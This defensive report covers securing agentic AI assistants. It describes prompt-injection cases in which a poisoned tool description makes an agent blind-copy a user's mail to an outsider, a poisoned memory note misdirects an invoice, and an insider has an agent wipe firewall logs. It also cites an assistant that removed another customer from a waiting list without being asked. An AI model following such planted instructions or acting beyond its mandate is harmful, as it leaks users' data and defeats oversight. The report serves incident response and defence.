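
$$pH > (1-p)c$$

At the scanner's precision of 0.6%, $H$ must exceed about 160 times $c$. If a hold takes one minute of Dana's time, the possible loss must be equivalent to nearly three hours of it. A leaked password easily meets that threshold, but a misplaced calendar entry doesn't.

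The loss is usually largest when nobody can undo the action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written with US, Canadian, New Zealand and UK agencies, advises classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The guidance recommends human approval before high-impact actions, and says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. The NSA (2026), a co-author, announced the guidance on 30 April.

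For Dana's assistant, that could lead to these defaults:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Thursday's events | Nothing to undo | Record |
| Move one of Dana's own appointments | Yes, if the log keeps the old time | Record |
| Save a note with payment details | Yes, unless a later session uses it first | Quarantine until someone confirms it |
| Reply to Priya alone about a meeting time | No, but the likely harm is small | Record |
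| Send mail to a new outside address | No | Ask, showing every recipient and the full text |
| Pay an invoice | Sometimes, with difficulty | Ask, after ordinary code has compared the account with finance's records |
| Delete an audit log | No | Block until a reviewer approves |

An irreversible action can look trivial. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't requested, and couldn't reverse the change.

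The guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a human as well for high-stakes ones. Approval by several agents is weaker protection than it sounds, because agents that use the same model and read the same hostile text could all approve the same mistake. People also make mistakes if they get too many requests, so a company should ask for human approval only for the cases in the last few rows of the table.

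### The cost of keeping traces

A trace that shows how an attack happened may also contain Dana's mail, Priya's private messages and a password from a tool result. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that collecting prompts, company data and access keys in one system makes that system an attractive target. A central store of traces has the same weakness, and it may hold data from every employee's agent.

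Some records can omit the full prompt. Liu's controllers log who requested an operation, which resource it involved and the reason for any refusal, but the new refusal records leave out authentication tokens and protected content. One controller's memory use grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 test workflows, or roughly 8 KB each. A company could keep such records for a long time and delete most full prompts sooner.

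Deleting prompts too soon would make memory attacks hard to investigate. Three weeks passed between the supplier's brochure and the misdirected invoice, so a two-week retention limit would have erased the source. The text behind each saved memory should be kept at least as long as the memory.

Credentials are different because an investigator rarely needs their values. The recorder can replace each one with a fingerprint made with a separate secret key, and an investigator can still find every place where the same credential appeared. Some credentials will still end up in the record because the recorder fails to recognize them. Help Net Security reports that Agent Memory Guard missed two in a test because their formats differed slightly from what its rules expected. The joint guidance recommends credentials that expire after each job, which limits what a thief can do with any left in the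 record.

The guidance also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. The company should log who reads the traces too, since an employee with access could misuse them.

### After a confirmed attack

Suppose an analyst confirms that the time zone converter caused the blind copies, and that Dana's assistant also saved the attacker's address in a note. Disconnecting the converter would remove only one source of the problem, because the note would remain. The response needs six steps, each of which depends on records collected beforehand.

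| Step | What the team does | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Halts the agent and saves its current prompt and pending calls | Run identifier, scheduled jobs and any agents it started |
| Disable the tool | Disconnects the converter for every user and keeps a copy of its definition | Each version of the definition, and the runs that loaded it |
| Revoke credentials | Replaces keys, passwords and tokens that the attacker may have obtained | Tool arguments and results, file reads, and changes to identities or permissions |
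| Find affected sessions | Lists every session that loaded the definition or retrieved the note, and reviews its actions | Full prompts, memory reads with record identifiers, and tool calls |
| Restore memory | Returns to a snapshot from before the first bad write, then adds back legitimate notes | Snapshots, and every memory write with its time and source |
| Check for copies | Searches summaries, saved procedures, shared files and other agents' memories | Memory merges, file writes and messages between agents |

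Stopping the visible conversation may not stop everything the agent started, because it could have scheduled a job or delegated work. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches and rollback, and warns that agents may keep their access if nobody decommissions them properly.

The team also has to check what the blind copies contained. The converter's owner never needed Dana's mail token, but a copied message might include a password or a link to a private document. The team should replace any exposed passwords and links and tell the people whose information leaked.

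Investigators can't use account logs to separate an attacker's actions from legitimate ones if both came through the agent. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent performed every action. Investigators would need to search by tool version and memory record as well as by account.

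The date of the first bad write determines which snapshots are clean. Suppose the assistant saved the note on 5 March and the analyst found it on 26 March. If the company takes a snapshot every Sunday (1, 8, 15 and 22 March), only the 1 March snapshot is clean. Restoring it would remove more than three weeks of notes. The team could then review notes from trusted sources and add them back, if the log contains their text and origin.

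The team should search for the address and follow the log of merges and file writes. Searching only for the note's exact words could miss copies, because the assistant may have summarised the note or turned it into a general rule about meeting mail. The team should then repeat Dana's original request in a simulated mailbox and check the recipients. Even if they are correct, a copy could remain that a different request might retrieve.

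### Giving alerts a common label

Standard categories help teams count similar incidents and choose the right response. OWASP's list for MCP includes tool poisoning as MCP03, according to Shaikh and Montaruli. Its list for agentic applications includes memory poisoning as ASI06. An analyst would label the converter's description MCP03 and the saved note ASI06, as a reminder that removing the tool won't clean the memory.

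OWASP's lists mostly name risks and weaknesses, while MITRE ATLAS catalogues the goals and techniques of attackers who target AI systems. Under ATLAS, the converter case would involve prompt injection as a technique and data theft as a goal. Using both kinds of label lets a team distinguish two poisoned tools with different purposes.

Some cases need a more specific label. *MCP-38* (2026) has a separate category, MCP-10, for poisoned tool descriptions. *AgentTrust* (2026) mentions OWASP's term "excessive agency", which would suit an assistant that had permission to pay invoices but never needed it. That label describes the company's own mistake and suggests a fix even if nobody identifies the attacker.

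The joint guidance warns that OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS focus on model vulnerabilities and may not fully cover attacks unique to agents. Analysts should also be able to change an alert's label, because the cause may not be clear at first. When the hidden recipient first triggers an alert, the evidence supports only the label "unexpected recipient", and the cause could still be a tool, a memory or the model.

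### Limiting what the agent can do

One argument for relying on permissions instead of detection is that models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Shaikh and Montaruli cite theoretical work that presents reliable separation as impossible for agents exposed to hostile text. They also note that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection, and that any model update could change that resistance. Detectors offer no guarantee either. *Passing the Test You Trained On* calls its own detection rates upper bounds, because an attacker who knew the detector would lower them.

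A permission check can stop an attack without recognising it. If Dana's assistant can write only to her colleagues, it can't send the converter's owner a copy, however persuasive the tool description is. The joint guidance recommends giving agents the minimum access for each task, issuing credentials only when necessary and checking authorisation at every request.

Some designs, including CaMeL, also control where data can go. Liu summarises others, including Fides and AgentFlow. Fides labels information for confidentiality and integrity and enforces rules about its use. AgentFlow applies rules to the paths labelled data may take through an agent's tools.

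These limits can make the agent less useful. Liu found that strict grants can block legitimate variations in a call's arguments. But when Liu replayed recorded calls against relaxed rules, four real exploits got through. A company also has to write the rules and keep them current. If Dana starts working with a new supplier, her assistant can't reply to the supplier until someone adds its address or approves the message.

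Permissions also can't prevent every misuse of an agent's legitimate access. One of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples is an agent with broad permission to update company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. Narrower permissions would have protected the logs, but they wouldn't stop an agent from putting a secret in an ordinary message to an approved address. Systems that track data could catch the secret if it were labeled correctly.

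A poisoned memory that makes the assistant recommend one supplier over another is even harder to detect, because the assistant needs no extra permission to give bad advice and no secret leaves the company. Only checks on the memory's source and its influence on the answer are likely to expose it.

Limits on an agent's actions can make detection more practical by reducing the number of actions that need a check. Suppose code prevents Dana's assistant and others like it from writing to any new outside address without review, and only 50 of 1,000 sessions try to do so. With a false-positive rate of 19%, a detector that checks only those 50 sessions would raise fewer than 10 false alarms, compared with 188 if it checked them all. However, the detector might make more mistakes on these unusual sessions, and it would miss any attack that uses an already approved address.
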